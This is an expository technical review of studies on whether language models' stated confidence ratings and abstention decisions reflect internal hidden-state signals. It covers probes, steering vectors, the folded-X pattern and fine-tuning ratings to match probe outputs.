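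Gemma's revisions were related to its earlier verdicts, which were included in the prompt. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had approved. For the wrong answers it had approved, the prompt always contained a Y, so the verdict can't explain which ones it changed. The post-answer state predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the outside signals. The state therefore carries information about what Gemma will do next, beyond its verdict.

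Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on the states and measured the effect on error detection. Their measure, d′, compares how often Gemma approves right and wrong answers and is 0 if the model can't tell them apart. Replacing the answer's initial vectors with averages lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the post-answer state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the state at the next token had no effect, although a probe could read the verdict there too.

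In the earlier experiments on ratings, restoring the state at this same position recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence. So a state at one position can influence both the rating and the verdict, which is the closest these studies come to showing a common cause. But different parts of that state may affect the two, or the state may only pass on what the answer was. The verdict also doesn't depend on this position alone. Replacing the post-answer state with an average had no effect unless the state at the answer's last token was replaced too. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the last token's state replaced and 0.31 with both. Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results.

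The last row of the table is the weakest finding. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, none of the outside signals predicted whether the new one would be right. The post-answer state predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614 in Gemma and 0.679 in Qwen. A classifier using only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.585 for the second answer's correctness in Gemma, though the paper doesn't say whether this was on the same 856 cases. The state may contain some information about whether Gemma could find the right answer, but not much.

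### Holding difficulty constant

The abstention study's difficulty score addresses the alternative explanation most directly for GPT-4o, because the score is based on GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 attempts. GPT-4o's ratings and log-probability confidence both predicted abstention after the researchers controlled for this score. For the other models, the score is a noisier measure of what they find hard. Its correlation with Gemma's own success rate was only 0.44, and difficulty that it misses could still link Gemma's ratings to its choices, as in the example of the wrongly sorted questions. The ten numbers that summarise each question also retain only 23% of the variation in the original description, so the controls could have failed to remove the effect of a habit of being cautious about certain topics.

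Another check used hidden states at the end of each question, before the options appeared. These states did not predict Gemma's ratings or its log-probability confidence at all, so the question alone is unlikely to have determined either measure. The options might have, since four similar names are harder to choose between than four very different ones, and anyone reading the options can see that difference.

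For error detection, Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to estimate how reliably Gemma could produce each fact. Adding the post-answer state to this estimate and the outside signals raised the AUROC for predicting whether Gemma would change its answer from 0.919 to 0.958. They also report that the probe for the verdict was almost at right angles to a probe for Gemma's knowledge (cosine 0.007). They treat this as confirmation that the verdict does not follow difficulty, but a low cosine can't establish that. The improvement in AUROC is better evidence.

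The strongest control keeps the question the same and changes the answer. For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write three wrong answers: a plausible one, a clearly wrong one and one from an unrelated subject. They then presented these to Gemma as a candidate's answers. Gemma approved 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. Its average confidence also fell, from 0.31 to 0.12 to 0.06. Since the questions were identical, their difficulty can't explain these differences. Gemma's ratings and verdicts must both respond to how well an answer fits its question.

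However, the fit is partly visible in the text, and Gemma was better at rejecting these answers than its own mistakes. On the same questions, it approved 59% of its own mistakes. Another model that read the same questions and answers might have flagged many of the same errors. Kumaran and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show that Gemma has any special access to its own mistakes.

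## Which internal variable the rating follows

Gemma's ratings and its verdicts on its own answers both depend on the hidden state just after the answer, but that doesn't establish what the state represents. The prompt asks for the chance that the answer is right, but the state behind the rating might instead reflect commit-readiness, the model's disposition to stand by its answer when it can later withdraw it. Commit-readiness and the chance of being right will often rise together, because a model that withholds doubtful answers is readier to commit to the ones that look right. They differ if a model stands by its answers on a topic where it is often wrong, or withholds them on a topic where it is usually right.

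### Predicting the decision and predicting the truth

Kumaran compared the two by having four models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, rate their confidence in each answer, and then either give the answer to a user or abstain. The questions came from SimpleQA, which has factual questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, which has science and maths questions with ten. Each model rated its answers once with one of ten phrases and once with a number from 0 to 100.

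The rating and the decision came from separate prompts, each containing the question, the options and the model's answer. The decision prompt did not include the rating, so the model could not copy it. Abstaining also did not compete with the answers, unlike in the earlier abstention study.

For each confidence signal, Kumaran calculated

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

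For the first AUROC, lower confidence counts as predicting abstention. A positive gap means the signal predicts the model's decision better than the truth. The table gives the results on SimpleQA for phrase ratings and log-probability confidence.

| Model | Rating: correctness | Rating: abstention | Gap | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
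| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 | 0.74 | 0.84 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

Kumaran also tested four reasoning models, and tested the non-reasoning models with a second version of the decision prompt. Over all 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the gap for ratings averaged +0.16. The average gap for log-probability confidence, over 23 combinations, did not differ reliably from zero. The contrast is less clear in some models. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-4o's phrase ratings and log-probabilities had almost the same gap, although its number ratings had a larger one (+0.24).

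### How a threshold produces a gap

A rating can have a large gap even if it perfectly estimates the chance that an answer is right. In the earlier example, a signal has four equally common levels, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and answers are right at exactly those rates. If the model reports this signal as its rating and abstains whenever the signal is below 0.5, the rating predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.75, because some answers rated 0.8 are wrong and some rated 0.2 are right. The gap is +0.25, larger than the average gap Kumaran found.

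To test this explanation, Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness and fitted a regression:

rating = a + b × (log-probability confidence) + remainder

If a rating were only a noisy report of that evidence, the remainder would be noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the rating also contained something specific to the decision, the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness.

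The part of the phrase ratings not shared with log-probability confidence had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness over the eight combinations of non-reasoning model and question set. The abstention figure ranged from 0.54 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA to 0.77 for Gemma 4 on the same questions. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from log-probability confidence whatever it shared with the phrase ratings. That remainder had a median AUROC of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness. The two remainders therefore predicted abstention about equally well, but the log-probability remainder was clearly better at predicting correctness.

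In several combinations, the remainder of the rating had an AUROC for correctness below 0.5, meaning that answers with higher remainders tended to be wrong more often. Kumaran treats this reversal as strong evidence against the idea that ratings contain extra information about correctness. Part of the reversal is an artefact of tied ratings. When many answers have the same rating, subtracting a multiple of log-probability confidence ranks them in reverse order of that confidence. Gemma 4 rated 292 of 296 MMLU-Pro answers at 100, and the remainder had an AUROC of 0.215. Log-probability confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on the same answers, and reversing its order would give 0.21.

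The same artefact could have lowered the median of 0.49 for phrase ratings. Another of Kumaran's analyses avoids it by using phrase ratings, number ratings and log-probability confidence together to predict correctness. Log-probability confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the regression's explanatory power, while phrase ratings alone accounted for 0.2% to 13%. The phrase ratings therefore added little information about correctness, even if they were not misleading.

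### How good a stand-in log-probabilities are

In models that answer without reasoning, log-probability confidence was Kumaran's best predictor of correctness, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for phrase ratings. The test can work even if log-probability confidence doesn't capture all of a model's evidence. If it had missed much of the evidence in the ratings, the rest of the variation in the ratings should have predicted correctness, but it hardly did.

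The test is much weaker for reasoning models. By the time such a model finishes reasoning, it usually gives one option nearly all the probability, so the probabilities no longer reflect how uncertain it was while reasoning. Kumaran tried to get around this by cutting off the reasoning at or near its end and reading the probabilities there. Even so, ratings predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence did in four of the seven combinations where both were available. Because log-probability confidence is such a poor proxy for these models' uncertainty, removing its contribution from the rating leaves much of the rating's information about correctness.

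The raw gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations for reasoning models, with a median of +0.16, but a threshold could explain that. After Kumaran removed the effects of log-probability confidence and answer correctness from the ratings, they kept a median of 87% of their ability to predict abstention, measured by how far the AUROC was above 0.5.

Controlling for whether each answer was actually right cannot rule out a threshold either. In the four-level example, the rating is simply the chance of being right. Subtracting the average rating of right answers from each right answer's rating, and the average rating of wrong answers from each wrong answer's rating, still leaves an AUROC of 0.955 for abstention, so the rating keeps 91% of its predictive ability. This is because correctness is a single outcome, and an answer that turned out to be right may have had a low chance of being right.

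The prompts for reasoning models also included their reasoning. If a model had written that it was unsure between two options, that text could have influenced both its confidence rating and its decision whether to commit to the answer. The shared variable might then be the text rather than a hidden state that existed before it was written.

### Readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate

Even in the models without reasoning, the leftover part of the rating could come from errors in an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right in both chemistry and history, but internally estimates an 80% chance of being right for every chemistry answer and 40% for every history answer. It reports these estimates as ratings and withholds any answer rated below 50%. Its ratings would then predict abstention perfectly but correctness no better than chance, even though they track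 an internal estimate of correctness, because that estimate is inaccurate.

Kumaran accepts part of this point, writing that a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence. The paper concludes that a rating is a "behaviour-facing" signal and a partial report of the model's readiness to commit to an answer. The regressions support the claim that ratings contain something associated with the decision and largely unrelated to correctness, but they don't show whether this is a disposition to commit or a mistaken belief about the answer.

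Changing the reasons for committing to an answer while keeping the evidence fixed could separate the two. Kumaran's two decision prompts do part of this. The standard prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is better to be safe, and the neutral prompt omits it. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The same ratings, collected with a separate prompt, predicted its decisions about equally well in both cases (AUROCs of 0.71 with the warning and 0.76 without). The model would produce this result if it compared an estimate of correctness with a movable threshold.

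A fuller test would also put a warning before the request for a rating. If the state after the answer represents readiness to commit to that answer, a warning about the consequences of mistakes should lower both the state and the rating. If it represents the chance of being right, neither should change. The warning would have to mention only the consequences, because telling the model that some questions have no correct option also gives it a reason to think its answer is wrong.

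### The state after the answer

Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden states at the post-answer position, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain. One probe predicted whether the answer was right, and the other predicted whether the model would later abstain. On SimpleQA, the abstention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38, while the correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66. The three confidence signals combined predicted abstention with an AUROC about 0.12 lower than the hidden state's, so the hidden state contains information about the decision that the ratings and log-probabilities don't fully capture. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.95 for abstention and 0.64 for correctness.

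The objection to the gap in the ratings also applies to the difference between 0.94 and 0.66. The decision is the model's own later output, and anyone who knew the model's estimate and threshold could predict the decision exactly. Correctness also depends on facts that the model may get wrong. In the four-level example, a probe that read the signal perfectly would score 1 for the decision and 0.75 for correctness.

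The directions of the two probes were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01. As with Miao and Ungar's directions for accuracy and ratings, this is only weak evidence that the two quantities are unrelated, particularly because the correctness probe worked poorly.

As a control, Kumaran probed the model's state at the end of the question. The probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68, so most of the signal must form later. But this position comes before both the list of options and the answer, so the model might have formed much of the signal while reading the four options, which can be similar or dissimilar. A probe at the end of the options would show how much of the signal depends on the answer itself.

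The answers fell into two distinct groups along the decision probe's direction. The smaller group held 15.7% of them, close to Gemma 4's abstention rate of 15.3%. Kumaran concludes that the state is nearly all-or-nothing, as if the model had already decided. But a probe with thousands of weights can separate its own training cases into two groups even when the underlying quantity is continuous. The paper's methods specify held-out scores for the AUROCs but not for this analysis.

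### Steering the part specific to ratings

To test whether the state affects the decision, Kumaran averaged the post-answer states of the 100 answers with the highest phrase ratings and subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest. A similar vector for log-probability confidence came from correct answers only. In layers 31 to 40 of Gemma 4, the two vectors had cosines of 0.35 to 0.48. Kumaran removed the overlap by calculating

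v(specific) = v(rating) − (v(rating) · u) u

where u is the log-probability vector scaled to a length of 1. What remains is at right angles to the log-probability vector.

Kumaran then added the remaining vector at the last token of the decision prompt on 200 other questions. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence made it abstain slightly less often, but it already abstained so rarely that the rate could not fall much. The part specific to log-probabilities also changed how often it abstained. Both kinds of confidence therefore seem to influence the decision separately.

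This experiment is the most direct evidence that something other than log-probabilities links ratings to commitment, but it doesn't establish that this link is commit-readiness. The vector may include an estimate of correctness that log-probabilities miss. Kumaran also took the states from one position and added the vector at another, so the experiment shows that the direction can change a decision, but not that the model normally carries the state from the answer to the decision. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much abstention rises from the disturbance alone.

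The two vectors could not be separated this way in Gemma 3. Their cosine was about 0.80 at layer 32, where the decision was easiest to read. Removing the overlap would have left only 36% of the rating vector's squared length, compared with 77% or more in Gemma 4, and Kumaran did not attempt it. The main interventions that changed ratings through the post-answer state used Gemma 3, so researchers have not yet shown in any single model both that its ratings depend on this state and that the part specific to ratings controls whether it commits.

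### How stable commitment is

Several experiments suggest that different ways of measuring commitment often give different results, which makes "commit-readiness" less useful as a name for a single variable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that told them to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

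Without the extra line, the models' decisions were also only loosely related to their ratings. They answered about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Moon's models are much smaller than most of Kumaran's, and they answered or abstained in a single reply. The results are compatible with a positive decision–truth gap, which depends on the order of the ratings and not on how many answers a model withholds. But they show that the reply format can produce a high abstention rate without changing how ready the model is to stand by each answer.

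Persistence is another possible sign of commitment, but it can conflict with abstention. When Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of the trivia questions it had repeatedly got wrong and 62% of the questions where it had kept a right answer. The model would therefore seem committed to its repeated errors if judged by persistence alone, but not if judged by abstention alone.

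The format of the rating also matters. In Kumaran's study, the rank correlation between phrase and number ratings of the same answers was between 0.36 and 0.51 on SimpleQA, and as low as 0.03 on MMLU-Pro, so one internal variable cannot closely determine both kinds of rating. Number ratings predicted GPT-4o's decisions on SimpleQA better than phrases did (0.84 against 0.71), while phrases predicted Gemma 4's better (0.80 against 0.61).

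High ratings may not require a dedicated internal variable. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, the researchers suppressed the 20 features that did most to make Qwen3-4B hedge. This reduced appropriately uncertain wording from 99% to 0% on puzzles with uncertain answers where the model's original wording had been correct. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty left confident wording at 100%. The researchers conclude that the model is confident by default and that a small set of features overrides this when the clues leave the answer open. If ratings work similarly, a rating of 95% may mean only that those features were not active.

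### Whether answer scores represent evidence

Kumaran's regressions are based on the assumption that log-probability confidence is evidence about correctness. A model's score for an answer could instead be a rough preference that happens to correlate with correctness. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in the picture experiments described earlier, using the gap between the model's scores (logits) for its two possible answers. They did not collect confidence ratings, so their results do not show which internal variable a rating follows.

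They used a framework from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence, which has the same form as Fleming and Daw's first-order model. The experimenter sets the strength of the evidence, Δ, which is positive for one answer and negative for the other, and the decision-maker has only a noisy version of it:

d = Δ + noise

The sign of d determines the choice, and its size determines confidence, the chance that the choice is correct. If the score gap reflects d, it should have four signatures:

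1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
2. The score gap shifts towards that answer as the evidence gets stronger.
3. Among equally difficult cases, choices with a larger gap are more often right.
4. As the task gets easier, the average size of the gap rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones.

The last of these is the folded-X pattern. To see where it comes from, suppose the noise is equally likely to be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and that a positive d gives the right answer.

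| Comparison | The five possible values of d | Share right | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (Δ = 1) | −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| Easy (Δ = 3) | −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 80% | 4 | 1 |

Noise has to outweigh much more evidence to cause an error in the easy comparison, so d ends up only just on the wrong side. On a graph of confidence with easier tasks further right, the line for right answers rises and the line for errors falls, forming half of an X.

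### Where the pattern held

Kumaran and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini 3 Flash on simple picture tasks, though they did not give every model every task. They also asked Qwen and Gemma 3 which of two large cities had more people. They showed Qwen and Gemini computer-generated scenes with varying amounts of blur and asked whether two groups of objects were equal in number, or whether a certain object was present.

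The table gives the slope of the score gap against the strength of the evidence or, for the blurred scenes, against the sharpness of the picture. The units differ between tests, so only the signs of the slopes are comparable.

| Model and task | Slope for right answers | Slope for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrast | +48.7 | Flat |
| Gemini 3 Flash, contrast | +13.8 | −19.1 |
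| Qwen 2.5 7B, city populations | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B, city populations | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, blurred scenes (counting) | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, blurred scenes (counting) | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, blurred scenes (finding an object) | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, blurred scenes (finding an object) | +0.62 | +0.14 |

The full pattern appeared in every picture task the researchers analysed except Gemma 3's contrast task. They excluded one of Gemma 4's tasks because its answers were close to chance. The pattern also held for the city question, which is closer to trivia because the model has to recall the evidence. But Qwen got only 61.8% of the pairs right, and its score gap predicted which ones with an AUROC of just 0.59, so a signal can have all four signatures and still predict correctness poorly.

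In the blurred scenes, using the gap along with the amount of blur still improved predictions of correctness, raising the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. But the slope for wrong answers was close to flat or slightly positive. The researchers don't count this as a failure of the theory because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so they could not specify how it should affect d. This is reasonable, but it limits the theory's testable predictions to tasks simple enough for an experimenter to define the evidence in advance.

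Even a good estimate of correctness may not produce the folded-X pattern. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, showed that the pattern depends on the decision-maker having no reliable evidence about how easy each case is. With enough such evidence, confidence should be higher on easier cases for both right and wrong answers.

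The example above illustrates this if the noise is normally distributed with the same variance, 8, and the decision-maker knows how strong the evidence is but not which answer it favours. The chance of being right is then 1 / (1 + e^(−2Δ|d|/8)), with Δ taken as positive. A typical error in the hard comparison has |d| = 2 and a confidence of 62%. In the easy one, |d| is 1 but confidence is 68%, because a lead of a given size makes a correct answer more likely when the evidence is stronger. A model can often detect how blurred a picture is, so something similar may have happened in the blurred scenes.

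Finding the pattern isn't strong evidence for statistical decision confidence either. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025) compared seven formulas for confidence, including the entropy of the possible answers and the difference between the top two. All seven predicted the pattern, in which confidence rises for right answers and falls for errors as a task gets easier. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the score gap is more than a heuristic preference, but several simple heuristics would have produced the same pattern.

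### From answer scores to ratings

The score gap also predicted whether a model would give an answer or withhold it. After Qwen answered the contrast questions, the researchers told it to abstain unless it thought its answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of the rest were correct. The gap predicted these decisions with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the true difference in contrast.

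The researchers call this policy near-optimal, which is true of the order in which Qwen withheld answers but not of how many it withheld. Since 91.2% of the withheld answers were right, Qwen should have committed far more of them under a 60% threshold. The researchers chose the 60% wording because more permissive prompts made Qwen commit almost every answer and stricter ones made it commit almost none. As in Moon's experiments, the wording largely determined how often the model abstained.

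Even if answer scores represent evidence in simple tasks, ratings follow them only loosely. Across Kumaran's eight combinations of non-reasoning model and question set, log-probability confidence explained between 2% and 16% of the variance in phrase ratings. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) looked for the folded-X pattern in ratings themselves, using 60 questions in two-choice, four-choice and open-ended versions. People were generally more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, although their confidence in errors rose again on the easiest questions. GPT-4's ratings separated right from wrong answers less clearly, and the pattern changed with the question format. The shape of these curves is uncertain because there were only 15 questions at each of four difficulty levels.

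## Training ratings to match a reading of the hidden state

Probes of a model's hidden states often predict its errors better than its confidence ratings do. In 2026, researchers tried several ways of changing models so that their ratings match the probe's output, which would let users who see only text benefit from the probe without access to hidden states. Calibration improved a good deal, but it is harder to tell whether the models base the new ratings on an internal state.

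### Replacing the model's ratings with the probe's

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tests two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model reasons about a factual question, then writes an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 100. The researchers used 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA to train a linear probe that predicts whether the answer will be correct from the hidden state at the last token before the answer.

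To turn the probe's output into training data, they sampled 20 responses to each of 15,000 trivia questions. If the probe's output for a response was p, they changed the rating to 100p, rounded to a whole number. They also changed any confidence number in the reasoning and left everything else alone. For example, Qwen had answered "York" with a rating of 85 when asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow, but they kept "York" in the training data and changed only the confidence, to 66.

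A second model then checked whether the tone of the reasoning fitted the new number, and the researchers kept one fitting response per question. They used 10,000 of these to train the base version of each model, which had not yet been trained as a reasoning model. The table gives the results for Qwen, with "before" and "after" referring to the model's own ratings.

| Questions | Accuracy before | ECE before | ECE of probe | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC of probe | AUROC after |
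|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.928 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.090 | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.881 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.137 | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.796 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.113 | 0.627 | 0.704 | 0.671 |

Qwen's average ECE on the last three sets, which it was not trained on, fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and Ministral's fell from 0.634 to 0.140. The same training with the original ratings left Qwen's average at 0.522, so the new ratings caused nearly all of its improvement. Rescaling the original ratings with a curve fitted to TriviaQA gave an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA but 0.274 on the new sets.

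On SimpleQA, rating every answer 7% would have given a Brier score of 0.062, slightly better than the probe's 0.076. The probe did well there mainly by giving low ratings to the questions as a group, and a reader might have guessed from their obscurity that the model would get most of them wrong.

### What the probe's labels can teach

The probe is much better at identifying which questions a model can answer than which of its answers to a question are right. When Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked a right one above a wrong one only 65% of the time. The researchers therefore tried giving every response to a question the same target, the average of the probe's 20 outputs. This lowered Qwen's average ECE on the new sets further, to 0.099. Because the target didn't depend on the answer, this training cannot have taught the model to compare answers to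 the same question.

They also trained a version on each question's success rate, a label similar to the one Lin and colleagues used. With ten samples, the success rate estimated a question's true accuracy much better than the probe's average did (typical errors of 0.077 and 0.187). Yet the model trained on success rates had an ECE of 0.227 on the new sets. The researchers suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn because they depend only on what the hidden state represents, whereas success rates also vary for reasons the state doesn't represent, which the model can only memorise question by question. In support of this, the probe-trained model's ratings correlated more strongly with their training labels (0.920, compared with 0.858 for the model trained on success rates).

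The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove their explanation. Even if they are right, a label easy to learn from the hidden state may also be easy to learn from the question's wording, because the state partly represents topic and apparent difficulty.

Probe labels aren't essential for good ratings either. The researchers also applied ConfTuner, an existing method that adjusts the final rating to improve its Brier score against right and wrong answers. On the new sets, it had a better average AUROC than training on the probe's output for each response (0.815 against 0.783) and a slightly worse ECE (0.125 against 0.113). But its ratings agreed less well with any confidence stated during the reasoning. Where a response stated one, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after probe-based training.

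A model trained to match a probe's output also reproduces the probe's mistakes. In a multiple-choice version, the researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders. On questions where the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average output was 0.67 and the trained model's average rating was 69%.

### Low-rank fine-tuning on probe targets

Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, used a cheaper form of training called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of adjusting every number in a weight matrix W, LoRA leaves W fixed and learns a small correction:

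W(new) = W + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, while W contains 16.8 million.

Cacioli trained eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to give confidence ratings that matched targets from a probe on each model's own hidden states. Before training, the models' average ratings were about 95% to 99%, although the probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the eight models. After training, the ratings from models with up to 32 billion parameters separated right from wrong answers 91% to 115% as well as the probe did. The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834.

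Cacioli interprets the original problem as one of routing, in which the information exists but doesn't reach the position where the model writes its rating. Activation patching at that position worked in both directions (91% and 89% of the time) and left 83% of answers unchanged, while patching in the middle of the question did no better than chance. But as in the experiments on Gemma, a change at that position would affect the rating wherever the information came from. The effect also grew with depth, which could be because later layers are closer to the output. Cacioli notes that the experiments don't identify which components produce the effect.

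Cacioli's earlier study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, shows how much the results depend on the choice of training targets. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B using the share of ten sampled answers that were correct as the target. The planned experiment used only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were 95%, and the AUROC of the ratings fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In an unplanned second experiment with all the questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774, although nearly every rating was either 5% or 95%.

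As a control, Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, and the AUROC was then 0.501. Practice at writing varied numbers therefore doesn't explain the original result. But shuffling also breaks the link between the targets and question difficulty, so the control can't rule out that the model had learned to judge difficulty. Cacioli says success would not show a change in the model's underlying metacognitive capacity.

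### Setting the rating from outside

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar steer each rating to match a probe's estimate without changing the model's weights. Their accuracy probe estimates the chance of success from the hidden state at the end of the solve-only prompt. They then use a table of the average rating each steering strength produced on other questions to find the strength that matches the estimate, and apply it while the model rates the question. For example, if the probe's estimate is 30% and a strength of −0.6 gave an average rating of 30%, they apply −0.6.

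On maths problems, the ECE of the ratings, averaged over 50 samples per question, fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper describes this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, but these figures give factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

The researchers' own program steers the rating toward the probe's estimate. The results show that the probe can estimate accuracy and that the steering vector can control the rating, but the model never has to use its own accuracy signal. If a classifier given only the question made equally good estimates, steering the ratings toward those would improve calibration just as much. A user with access to the hidden states could also skip the steering and read the probe's estimate directly.

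### Reading the state or predicting the probe

A model trained on probe targets might have learned to use the same internal information as the probe, or it might have learned which questions usually get low numbers. The difference would matter if the model's knowledge later changed, as with the hospital that switched to a cheaper model.

Reasoning models can also base their ratings on the text of their own reasoning. The procedure in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* makes this especially easy, because it kept only responses whose tone matched the new rating. The model could have learned to give low ratings after writing hesitantly, which any reader of the text could also do.

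Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, gives an idea of how much of a probe's output is predictable before there is an answer. Kale first trained a probe to predict correctness from hidden states recorded after the model had answered and had been asked to rate its answer. This probe's output, t, then became the target for a second predictor, which used only hidden states from before the answer. If ĉ is the second predictor's output, training minimises

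Σ (ĉ − t)²

The language model doesn't change, and neither do its ratings. The table gives average AUROCs for predicting correctness in five open models.

| Questions | Pre-answer probe trained on correctness | Pre-answer predictor trained on t | Post-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the second predictor closed 58% of the gap between the two probes on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% on maths. The paper gives 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because it averaged the percentages over models. Either way, a model could match much of a post-answer probe's output by assessing the question alone. The predictors also worked on new datasets of the same kind, but did much worse when applied to a different kind, for instance when moved from factual questions to maths. This may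 be because they relied partly on which sorts of question a model finds hard within each subject.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a different model on the same targets. They could compute targets from Qwen's hidden states and train both Qwen and Ministral to produce them from the same questions and responses, then repeat this with targets from Ministral's hidden states. If each model learned its own targets better than the other model did, its internal information would probably have helped. Without that advantage, the text would be enough to explain the results. None of the experiments described here included this test.

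*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* makes the closest comparison, between two versions of Qwen. Training the reasoning model, whose hidden states the probe was trained on, gave an average ECE of 0.135 on the new sets, while training the base version gave 0.113. The model therefore didn't need to start with those exact states. But the two versions share most of their training, and the paper's explanation assumes that they represent the relevant information in the same way.

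Another test is to change the state after training. Raising a correctness probe's output from 30% to 70% requires increasing w·h, its weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, by

ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.3/0.7) = 1.69

Adding (1.69/|w|²)w to the hidden state, where w is the probe's weight vector, raises the probe's reading from 30% to 70%. The trained model's rating should rise from about 30% towards 70% if it uses this quantity, but should hardly move if the model has learned to estimate the number from the question. Researchers would need to repeat the test on the untrained model and with random directions. They would also need to swap in real hidden states, since the model may not use the probe's direction.

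Cacioli intervened on hidden states, but at the position where the model writes its rating. Miao and Ungar steered along a direction for the rating rather than the accuracy probe's direction. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports no intervention after training, and Kale's method produces no new ratings to test.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a related study of Llama-3.1-8B, includes interventions in its design. It compares the model's ratings with its uncertainty among answer options in a separate run, rather than with a probe's output. The two already agreed better than chance in the pretrained model, and LoRA training improved the agreement. The study also tests whether training carries over between ratings and decisions to delegate a question. Such transfer would be hard to explain if the model had only learned which numbers to write.

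Researchers can also look for cases where the probe and question difficulty disagree. Suppose other models get two questions right equally often, but Qwen's probe gives 80% for one and 30% for the other. A rating based on general difficulty would be about the same for both. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* includes a partial version of this test, which uses how often the model repeated an answer in place of question difficulty.

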